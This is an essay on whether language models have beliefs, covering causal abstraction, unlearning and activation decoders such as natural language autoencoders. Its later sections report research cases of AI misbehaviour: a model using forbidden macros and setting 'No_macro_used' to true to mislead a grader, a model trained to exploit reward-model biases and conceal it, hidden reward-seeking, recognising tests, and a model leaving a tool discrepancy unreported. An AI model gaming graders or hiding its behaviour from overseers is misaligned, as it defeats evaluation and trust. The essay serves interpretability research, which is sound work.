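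The story about Clouseau does suggest that we expect more than Dennett's patterns provide, because we expect there to be a fact about which belief he used. But we may be able to give up this expectation without giving up beliefs. Stich himself later came to doubt eliminativism for a related reason. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything we think about them, a few mistakes would show that beliefs don't exist, and neither does almost anything else. But if a word can refer to something we are very wrong about, it is hard to see why "phlogiston" doesn't refer to oxygen. Stich concluded that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski's *Unreal Beliefs*, hardly anyone now defends this radical view, although the debate about what beliefs are has revived.

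### Two ways to draw a skull

Ramsey and colleagues reported an early objection, which they credited to Dennett among others, that networks like theirs might never learn thousands of propositions. Language models have since learned that many, but it is less clear whether they store what they learn in the way Network A was supposed to.

Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks whose hidden units can't comfortably be interpreted as symbols. Most neurons in a language model fit this description, but some directions don't. In Othello-GPT, for example, researchers could change a single disc by adding one vector to the activations. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) warns against generalising from such successes. In an ordinary regression equation, nearly every term stands for some aspect of the thing it models. Duede argues that we have no good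 reason to believe this of the units and weights in deep networks in general, and that we should treat these networks as highly idealised models.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe networks that produce the same output but differ greatly inside. Each is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so that it draws one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations of them. The researchers used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures.

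Because the only inputs are coordinates, one can display everything a hidden neuron does as a picture. In the Picbreeder networks, many of these pictures showed recognisable parts or symmetries, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the ordinarily trained networks, the pictures were jumbled, and changing a weight tended to distort the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another.

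Both faults would matter for beliefs. If a network stores a fact in several pieces, changing one piece will leave the others unchanged, much as the edit to the Eiffel Tower's location changed only some of the model's related answers. If facts are entangled, changing one will disturb others.

However, each of these networks draws a single picture, so the experiment is only suggestive about models that learn from billions of sentences. A separate control for the mouth doesn't help a network that has to draw only one skull. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, kept choosing among variations, which favoured networks where small changes produced interesting pictures. A language model has to handle many combinations of the same people, places and relations, so keeping them separate is more useful there than in a network that draws one picture. Changing one weight at a time, as in the small network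 with three facts, can also make storage look more tangled than it is, because a change that affects only one fact may involve many weights at once.

### Removing facts from a language model

If a language model stored each fact in a separate direction in weight space, researchers should be able to delete facts one at a time. This would be useful for removing content such as private information or instructions for making weapons.

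Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL. In each layer of this model, the table of weights they treated as a memory takes keys of 6,400 numbers, so it can assign values independently to at most 6,400 keys. Beyond that, some keys must be combinations of others, as the fifth pattern was. The model can spread facts over the tables in its 48 layers, but then a change to one table may leave the same fact in another.

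An unlearning method can also make a fact hard to reach without deleting it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which nobody could guess from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Most of the information must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning methods had apparently blocked a route to it that many facts shared.

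This result raises a difficulty for both approaches. Before the retraining, a top-down interpreter would have had little reason to say that the model believed the forgotten facts, since the model no longer used them. A bottom-up investigator could say that the model still stored the facts, but would then have to explain why information with so little effect on the model's behaviour counts as a belief.

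Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions in weight space by how much a change along each one affects a model's predictions on average. A direction that matters only for reciting one passage has little effect on average, because most text doesn't involve that passage. When they removed the directions with little average effect, the models recited much less memorised text and mostly kept their ability to reason logically. But they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text to consult. The method separates broad kinds of ability better than it separates one fact from another.

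It may be easier to keep different content in separate parts of a network from the start of training than to separate it afterward. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues controlled which parts of a network each kind of training data could change, so they could then remove an ability by deleting the part that had learned it. This shows that training can produce a network with separate parts, but the researchers decided in advance what to separate, and they separated kinds of data rather than single beliefs.

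### How much structure is enough

Neither approach requires a separate weight for each belief. Bottom-up assignment requires contents that an investigator can tell apart and change separately, and these can be identified with either directions or neurons. Some overlap is acceptable if the side effects are small compared with the intended change. The approach fails for single beliefs if removing one always changes many others, though it may still work for concepts or whole bodies of information.

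Top-down ascription requires less structure inside the network than bottom-up attribution does, but more in its behaviour. The network's weights can be as mixed as Network A's, provided that one set of beliefs and goals explains its responses to new questions and evidence better than a list of its answers would. But to say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, a top-down theorist also needs the two beliefs to have contributed separately on that occasion. A record of his behaviour may not show whether they did.

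## Internal readings that fit equally well

Philosophers usually treat indeterminacy as a problem for the top-down approach, since different beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour, as they do for Ann and Cara. But the bottom-up approach faces it too, because anyone who looks inside a network still has to match its activity with contents, and more than one way of matching them can fit. For example, as we saw earlier, two autoencoders can divide up the same activity differently.

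### A stone that runs programs

The problem first came up in debates about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, uses the example of an adding machine. The machine contains buttons and displays, not numbers, but it adds because we can interpret the button presses and displays as numbers so that each display stands for the right sum. For Cummins, such an interpretation only has to exist. A machine with mislabelled buttons would still add, and we could work out which button stood for which number.

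Hilary Putnam and John Searle both objected that if we allow any interpretation at all, almost everything runs programs. Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 15 to 18 degrees, one degree at a time, and a program goes through the states A, B, B, A. If we interpret 15 and 18 degrees as A and 16 and 17 degrees as B, the stone has gone through the program's states in the right order. We can match the stone to any other four-step program by changing the interpretation.

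The standard reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with different input. If pressing a key would have put the program into state C, there must be something we could do to the stone that corresponds to pressing the key and would put the stone into a state that stands for C. Chalmers added in 1996 that a program's state usually has several parts. Each part needs its own counterpart in the object, and the counterparts must affect one another as the program's parts do, but nothing in the stone is organised this way.

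### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Interpretability researchers call a more precise version of this reply causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. Subjects see two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

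Suppose each object is 0 or 1, and a small network has four neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two activations add up to 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the other two do the same for the second pair. The network answers "yes" if the two sums are equal. We can test how it does the task in four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm. This one checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if the two results are the same.
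2. Align its variables with parts of the network. Here, neurons 1 and 2 stand for the first result, and neurons 3 and 4 for the second.
3. Swap a value. Run the algorithm on two inputs, copy the first result from one run into the other, and see what it answers. Then do the same in the network by copying the activations of neurons 1 and 2.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and calculate how often the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy.

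For example, the input (0, 0, 0, 1) has a matching pair and a non-matching pair, so the answer is "no". If we copy in the first result from (0, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm now has two non-matching pairs and answers "yes". The network also answers "yes", because both of its sums are now 1. Over all possible swaps of the first result, this alignment scores 100%. If we align the first result with neuron 1 alone, the score falls to 66%.

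In trained networks, variables rarely correspond so neatly to individual neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses the activations h in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then transform the result back with φ⁻¹. The map might be a rotation, which lets a variable correspond to a direction instead of a neuron. Researchers usually train φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and others had earlier found that a trained network matched the algorithm for pairs after a rotation, but not neuron by neuron.

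### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
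- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

The proof works because each input produces distinct activations in every layer. A complicated enough map can identify the input from these activations, calculate the value the algorithm would have at that point, and assign that value its own coordinate. Swapping coordinates produces combinations that don't normally occur, and the map can translate these into whatever activations lead to the right output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm for the network, much as the programmers did the thinking for Block's lookup table.

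Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps, since the proof doesn't show that anyone could find one. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size scored 100%, even though they can't do the task. They therefore fail the theorem's last condition, so the result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

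On the task with two pairs, small untrained networks scored over 80%. One algorithm, which copied the first object into an internal variable and did everything else in one step, scored only about 50% with every kind of map, even on trained networks. The map probably wasn't complex enough, because it could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not a much larger set.

In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, each to use a different known algorithm. Given three pairs, the networks had to say whether the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, then combines the results with "and".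 With linear maps, each network's own algorithm scored perfectly in the layer trained to carry the intermediate results, while the other algorithm scored only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is almost no evidence about the network.

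### Counting the rivals

The problem also arises with simple maps. For example, a network might take two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first two neurons compute 2a + b and a + 2b.

| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If activations above 1.5 count as "true", the first neuron stands for a and the second for b. If the threshold is instead 0.5 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second, the first stands for "a or b" and the second for "a and b". The next layer computes s, which is a third of the sum of the two activations, and ReLU(s − 1). The output is s − 2·ReLU(s − 1). s is above 0.5 when at least one input is 1, and ReLU(s − 1) is above 0.5 only when both are. So the network computes "or" and "and" in the second layer on the first reading,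 but in the first layer on the second reading. Both readings fit everything the network does without intervention.

Swapping activations between runs can distinguish these two readings. If we copy one first-layer activation at a time from one run to another and count outputs above 0.5 as "yes", the network's answers match the predictions of the a-and-b reading 88% of the time and those of the other reading 69% of the time.

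Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several interpretations often do equally well under swaps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same task and searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, meaning sets of neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that matched it under swaps. They tested only two of the 56 candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect scores, including some for each of the two.

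The network has only six hidden neurons, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and the total exaggerates how many very different explanations there are. But one perfect alignment for each algorithm would be enough to show that the score doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses. Even if we knew the algorithm, we might not know where to find its variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about causal abstraction in general, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignments between a given pair of models are not unique.

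Larger networks had more readings that fit equally well. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one interpreted circuit. They also found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

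Networks that had to do several tasks at once had fewer rival readings, at least up to four tasks. This makes sense, because a reading of a network that computes one simple function of two inputs has very little behavior to match. Language models do far more, which should rule out many readings, but they also have far more parts in which to find new ones. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know which effect is stronger.

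### Does it matter which reading is right?

One response is to accept all the readings. Geiger and colleagues think a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map would let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. They deny only that every such match is a good explanation. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which is the right level, and researchers studying networks might likewise choose the division that best serves their purpose.

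This works well for descriptions at different levels, which can all be true together, but less well for the rival descriptions that Méloux and colleagues counted, which disagree about what the same network computes and where. That disagreement matters when we want to know what the network will do in new situations, as we usually do, because two algorithms that have agreed so far may give different answers there. It may not matter if we only want to control a network that we have already tested on every input.

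### Only straight lines

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. The best argument for it, made about the Othello board, is that later neurons can directly use information that lies along a direction. A linear map therefore does little that the next layer couldn't do itself, whereas a complicated map may itself compute most of the content attributed to the network.

This argument doesn't show that networks use only such information, because several layers together can extract something more complicated. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the activity, so a single line could hold the same symbol at several places. Geiger and colleagues know of no such non-linear case in a large language model, but most researchers have looked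 only for linear ones.

In the experiment with three pairs, linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times. The researchers had trained those networks to keep each intermediate result in its own set of neurons, where a linear map would easily find it. The experiment shows that linear maps work if networks store intermediate results that way, but we wanted to justify the assumption that they do.

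Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the extra neuron is at −1 for "The man next to the counter" and 1 for "The woman next to the counter", while activity along the verb direction is −0.5 for both, so the model produces "is" in each case.

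We can also take a line halfway between these two directions and replace the activity along it in the man's sentence with the activity from the woman's. The sentences differ by 2 in gender and 0 in number. The part of this difference that lies along the line is 1 in gender and 1 in number, so the swap changes the activity along the verb direction from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

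We can dismiss this reading because the model still writes "The woman next to the counter is" without intervention. A reading that also fitted the model's ordinary output would be harder to dismiss. Sutter and colleagues call such combinations parasite features, and found them in real models by training linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found them in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

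### Simple algorithms and new names

Another restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will narrow the choice much. In their experiments, no circuit stood out as the simplest, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it needed one extra neuron. Geiger and colleagues are more hopeful, citing evidence that training favours compact solutions. If so, a network is more likely to have learned a simple algorithm.

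We also need some preference for simplicity to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network does the task with two pairs correctly except for one input, for which it behaves as if a non-matching pair matched. An algorithm with this exception built in as a special rule fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. This is the disjunction problem again, with "match, or this one pair that doesn't" in place of "dog, or horse in bad light".

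A third restriction requires a reading to work for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps for the mango sentences on names that hadn't appeared in training, the untrained model no longer matched the algorithm. A fully trained model still matched it perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one. Apparently, the untrained model's map had learned about particular names, while the trained model handled all names similarly.

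This seems to me the best of the three restrictions, because it doesn't assume how a network stores things. Geiger and colleagues justify it by what explanations are for. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, and we learn something if the child fails. They also report work by Huang and colleagues in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict the model's answers to altered questions, such as questions with prices in a different currency.

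But researchers have to decide which new inputs count as the same task. A network that fails with arrows may use a different algorithm, or it may use the same one and have trouble recognising arrows. The parasite feature could also pass this test, because a direction for gender may work just as well for nouns they haven't tried.

### Ann and Cara from the inside

These restrictions resemble the ones top-down theorists use. Lewis's appeal to natural properties rules out readings in terms of "grue", and the restriction to linear maps rules out variables that only a very complicated function could extract. Lewis also refused to explain every blunder as a clever plan, much as a preference for simple algorithms keeps us from building each mistake into the algorithm. His interpretations have to fit what Karl would do with different evidence, just as a good alignment has to fit new inputs. In each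 case, the facts collected so far allow several readings, so the investigator needs a further principle to choose one.

We can test some of these principles better than others. We can study how training shapes networks, and check our methods on networks whose algorithms we know. We know much less about which basic desires would be reasonable for a system unlike us. So the bottom-up investigator may be better placed to improve the constraints, though both approaches need them.

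Better constraints on algorithms might still not separate Ann from Cara. Suppose a network that decides whether to take an umbrella has a direction whose activity falls from 2.20 to 1.10 when the network receives the barometer reading. If we read this activity as the log odds of rain, we get Ann's credences. But Cara's odds are always Ann's divided by 21, so we could just as well subtract log 21 (about 3.04) first and get Cara's credences.

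| | Activity | Credence in rain, read as Ann's | Credence in rain, read as Cara's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the barometer | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| After the barometer | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Both readings use the same direction and differ only by a constant, so a preference for linear maps doesn't help us choose between them. Swapping activity doesn't help either. If we restore the earlier activity after the network has seen the barometer, the network will act as Ann would with a credence of 0.9, which is also how Cara would act with a credence of 0.3. We would also have to read the network's values differently, but we can do that in the same way.

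We could check how often it rains when the activity is 2.20. If it rains on nine out of ten such days, the network is right about the weather on Ann's reading and badly wrong on Cara's. That is a good reason to prefer Ann's reading only if we assume that the network's beliefs roughly fit its evidence, which is Lewis's principle of charity.

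## Reading attitudes directly from internal activity

Even though we could see every activation, we needed Lewis's principle of charity to decide whether the umbrella network had Ann's credences or Cara's. It may therefore be best to read a network's internal activity while also asking which beliefs and goals would make sense of it. Chalmers's thought logging is the most ambitious goal for methods of this kind.

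### What a thought log would contain

A thought logger takes the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the system's attitudes over time. Chalmers notes that Lewis suggested a form for the entries in 1974. Each entry records whether the subject, whom Lewis calls Karl, believes or desires something, how strongly and at what time, and gives a sentence that expresses the proposition. For a chess program, an entry might record a belief at move 23, held to degree 0.8, that we would express as "Moving the queen to f8 will win".

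Lewis hoped to analyse all attitudes in terms of belief and desire, but Chalmers would also let a log include others, such as suppositions. Each of Lewis's entries must also be written as a sentence in Karl's language or ours. A network may represent things that neither language can express, and we would need new notation to record them.

No log could be complete, because there is no end to beliefs of the form "p or q". One remedy is a searchable log that returns all the attitudes that meet a chosen criterion. Chalmers also mentions the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. If a system's beliefs sometimes depended on whether one of its computations would finish, a logger couldn't always determine what the system believed.

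A logger also needs a theory of which internal facts correspond to which attitudes, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers thinks theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts, but often leave several contents possible.

Most current methods also test only propositions that a researcher has already thought of, whereas a log should be able to include attitudes that no one anticipated. The reasoning that a model writes out before answering is an unreliable log. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which such reasoning often gave false reasons for the model's answers, and it probably leaves out many attitudes too.

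### Function first, then interpretation

The philosopher Robert Williams combines the two approaches in a layered theory of content. Function fixes the contents of perception and action, and interpretation fixes those of belief and desire. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) gives the example of Sally, who sees a tomato. Her experience represents a reddish round thing because it has the function of being produced by reddish round things. The correct interpretation of her beliefs and desires is then the one on which she responds best to reasons, including those her experiences give her.

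This order helps with Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection that an interpreter can't use Karl's evidence without already knowing how Karl interprets it. If function fixes what Karl's experiences represent, the interpreter can identify at least some of his evidence before assigning him any beliefs. The theory also gives a reason to prefer Ann's credences to Cara's if the evidence strongly supports rain.

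But like other theories based on function, it has trouble with chance duplicates such as Swampman. Williams accepts that if Sally had such a duplicate, the duplicate's experiences would represent nothing and would give the duplicate no reason to believe anything.

The original theory also held that an agent could have beliefs only if they matched, one to one, a system of separate inner states that linked experience to behaviour. The philosopher Adam Pautz objected that someone with Sally's conscious experiences and behaviour would surely share her beliefs, even if they thought by means of a connectionist network. Williams concedes that such a person could have beliefs and that his theory needs to change, but he maintains that the internal mechanism can matter. He says the creature would be "as dumb as a toaster" if that mechanism were a giant lookup table like Block's.

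This seems a reasonable position for language models too. We could treat reading text as a model's perception and writing text as its action, then interpret the rest. The interpretation would have to be consistent with how the model gets from input to output, but the model wouldn't need a separate part for each belief.

### Another sense of "top-down"

The 2023 paper *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues, uses "top-down" in a different sense, taken from cognitive neuroscience. Some researchers in that field explain thinking by individual neurons and the connections between them, while others start with patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues take the second approach to neural networks.

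To study honesty, for example, they gave a model pairs of prompts that told it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and found the direction that best captured the differences. They then used activity along this direction to measure honesty in new text, and could change the model's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations.

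This method is bottom-up because it assigns content to a direction without first working out what the model believes and wants. Top-down ascription would have to work these out before calling an answer dishonest, since being dishonest involves saying something one doesn't believe. The method also needs a separable part, a direction for honesty that researchers can measure and change without disturbing too much else.

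### Asking questions about activations

A direction gives a number for one concept, but a thought log has to be written in sentences, so researchers have trained language models as decoders that take another model's activations as input and produce text about them.

LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains a decoder to answer questions about a model from its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example of its training data. A user asks a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The decoder receives activations from this conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The right answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. The researchers know this from the prompt, so they can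 train and test the decoder without interpreting the activations themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. They found that the oracles answered better if they first learned to reconstruct text from activations. In one version of this training, the decoder must reproduce up to 50 tokens that came just before the activation. The training needs no labels, so data is plentiful.

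Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on between 16,000 and 3 million examples of the reconstruction exercise, then taught them to answer questions. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. On one test, oracles trained on 2 million or more examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the earlier text. Another oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might prevent some of these failures.

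None of this requires separable internal parts. The decoder receives whole activation vectors, so it could answer many questions about an unstructured state.

### From activations to text and back

The main method in the same paper, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it rewrites an activation vector as a few short paragraphs of English. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces ĥ, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimises the average of

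loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that led to good reconstructions, raised this to 60–80% in three Claude models. About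 95% of the text for this training resembled ordinary pretraining data.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. In some early experiments without the summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To check for a hidden code in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the words' ordinary meanings.

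They also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores improved over training, though not always by much. On a classification test, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

Like LatentQA, the method doesn't divide the vector into parts, so it can't show which part of the vector led to a given sentence. It also takes a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer would take 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer conversations.

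### What would make a decoder's sentence true

Suppose a decoder outputs the sentence "The model expects a reward for even numbers." In LatentQA, matching the training label does not make such a sentence true, because the labels come from the instructions in the prompt. If the model ignores an instruction, a decoder that gives the labelled answer describes the prompt correctly but not the model.

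Accurate reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true either. If the verbalizer swapped the words "hopes" and "fears" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions and the loss would stay the same. The words keep their usual meanings because both parts start as models of English and learn from the summaries, and because training penalizes drifting too far. So the language in the explanations about what a model is thinking comes partly from another model's guesses.

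Changing the activations provides a further test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's explanations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of that line. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

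The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the ones to choose, so it probably did more than make certain words likelier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the situation. The result is good evidence that the model used information about the reward, but it doesn't separate a change of belief from a change of desire. A model that still expected the reward but cared less about it would also give more odd numbers. Asking the model which numbers earn the reward would help distinguish the two. The original behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

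Editing an explanation also again requires separable parts, because one claim has to change while the others stay the same. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

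### What the decoder already knows

Explanations often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims damaged reconstructions more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

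We can check claims about a text by reading it, but we have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts. Activations also encode much about the text, and the verbalizer may use that information to guess at thoughts the model never had.

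One case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows the danger. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code that set "No_macro_used" to true. According to the verbalizer, the model was trying to mislead the grader. That is quite plausible, but a person who knew the instruction and read the code would probably suspect the same thing, so the explanation might be the verbalizer's own inference from what the activations encode about the code.

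The verbalizer may also contain information from its own training. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI responses during training. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a second AI system to find the cause of the model's behaviour. With a natural language autoencoder, this second system could succeed without seeing the training data. The autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study.

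But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the study and might have produced explanations that mentioned it regardless of the activation it received. However, explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring systems behind them, which suggests that the explanations depended on what the activations contained. A stronger test would be to give activations from an ordinary model to the same verbalizer and see whether its explanations still mentioned Oxford.

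Simpler decoders have less opportunity to add their own knowledge. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It calculates how small changes at a layer affect later activity, averages the results over many examples, and uses a single linear map for each layer. It outputs a set of concepts, so it leaves out how they combine and what attitude the model has towards them.

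### Does the model think it is being tested?

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this case to explain why internal methods are useful. The result could mean that the model was better behaved than earlier ones or that it had recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore changed the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested.

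Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this awareness in Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 took itself to be in a test. One such explanation was enough to flag the transcript. Since they couldn't observe the belief itself, they made changes that should strengthen or weaken it:

| Change | Expected effect on the belief | Result |
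|---|---|---|
| Using tests instead of ordinary coding sessions | Stronger | More than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% of coding sessions |
| Steering towards awareness of a test | Stronger | More transcripts flagged on all six tests |
| Steering away from awareness of a test | Weaker | Fewer transcripts flagged on all six tests |
| Making the prompts more realistic | Weaker | The same number or fewer flagged on all eleven tests |

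On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned being tested. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method flagged 26% of problems on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

These results are better evidence than the explanations alone, but they rely on top-down ascription. The researchers expected realistic prompts to weaken the belief because they assumed, in line with Lewis's principle of charity, that the model responds to evidence roughly as we would.

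The results also don't always separate a belief from a topic. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing tests, so the idea of a test would have been active whether or not the model thought it was in one. The results don't give the degree of belief that Lewis's format requires either, since flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.2. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, partly because 50 random tokens could easily miss the relevant passage.

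If the researchers had asked the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, it might have worked this out only then, or it might have lied. A verbalizer that receives one activation has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, though it could still guess.

### Choosing between explanations of the same behaviour

Internal evidence is most useful when a behaviour has several plausible explanations. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It might have planned to deceive the user about the tool's output, or it might have worked out the answer itself and paid little attention to the tool.

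The explanations favoured the second possibility, suggesting that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, though one would expect them earlier if it had planned to deceive. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each learned feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the 92 in the tool's output.

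The graphs are especially valuable because they don't depend on a decoder's ability to write a plausible story. Together, the results of the two methods make planned deception unlikely here. This doesn't fully excuse the model, which apparently registered the discrepancy as it answered but didn't report it.

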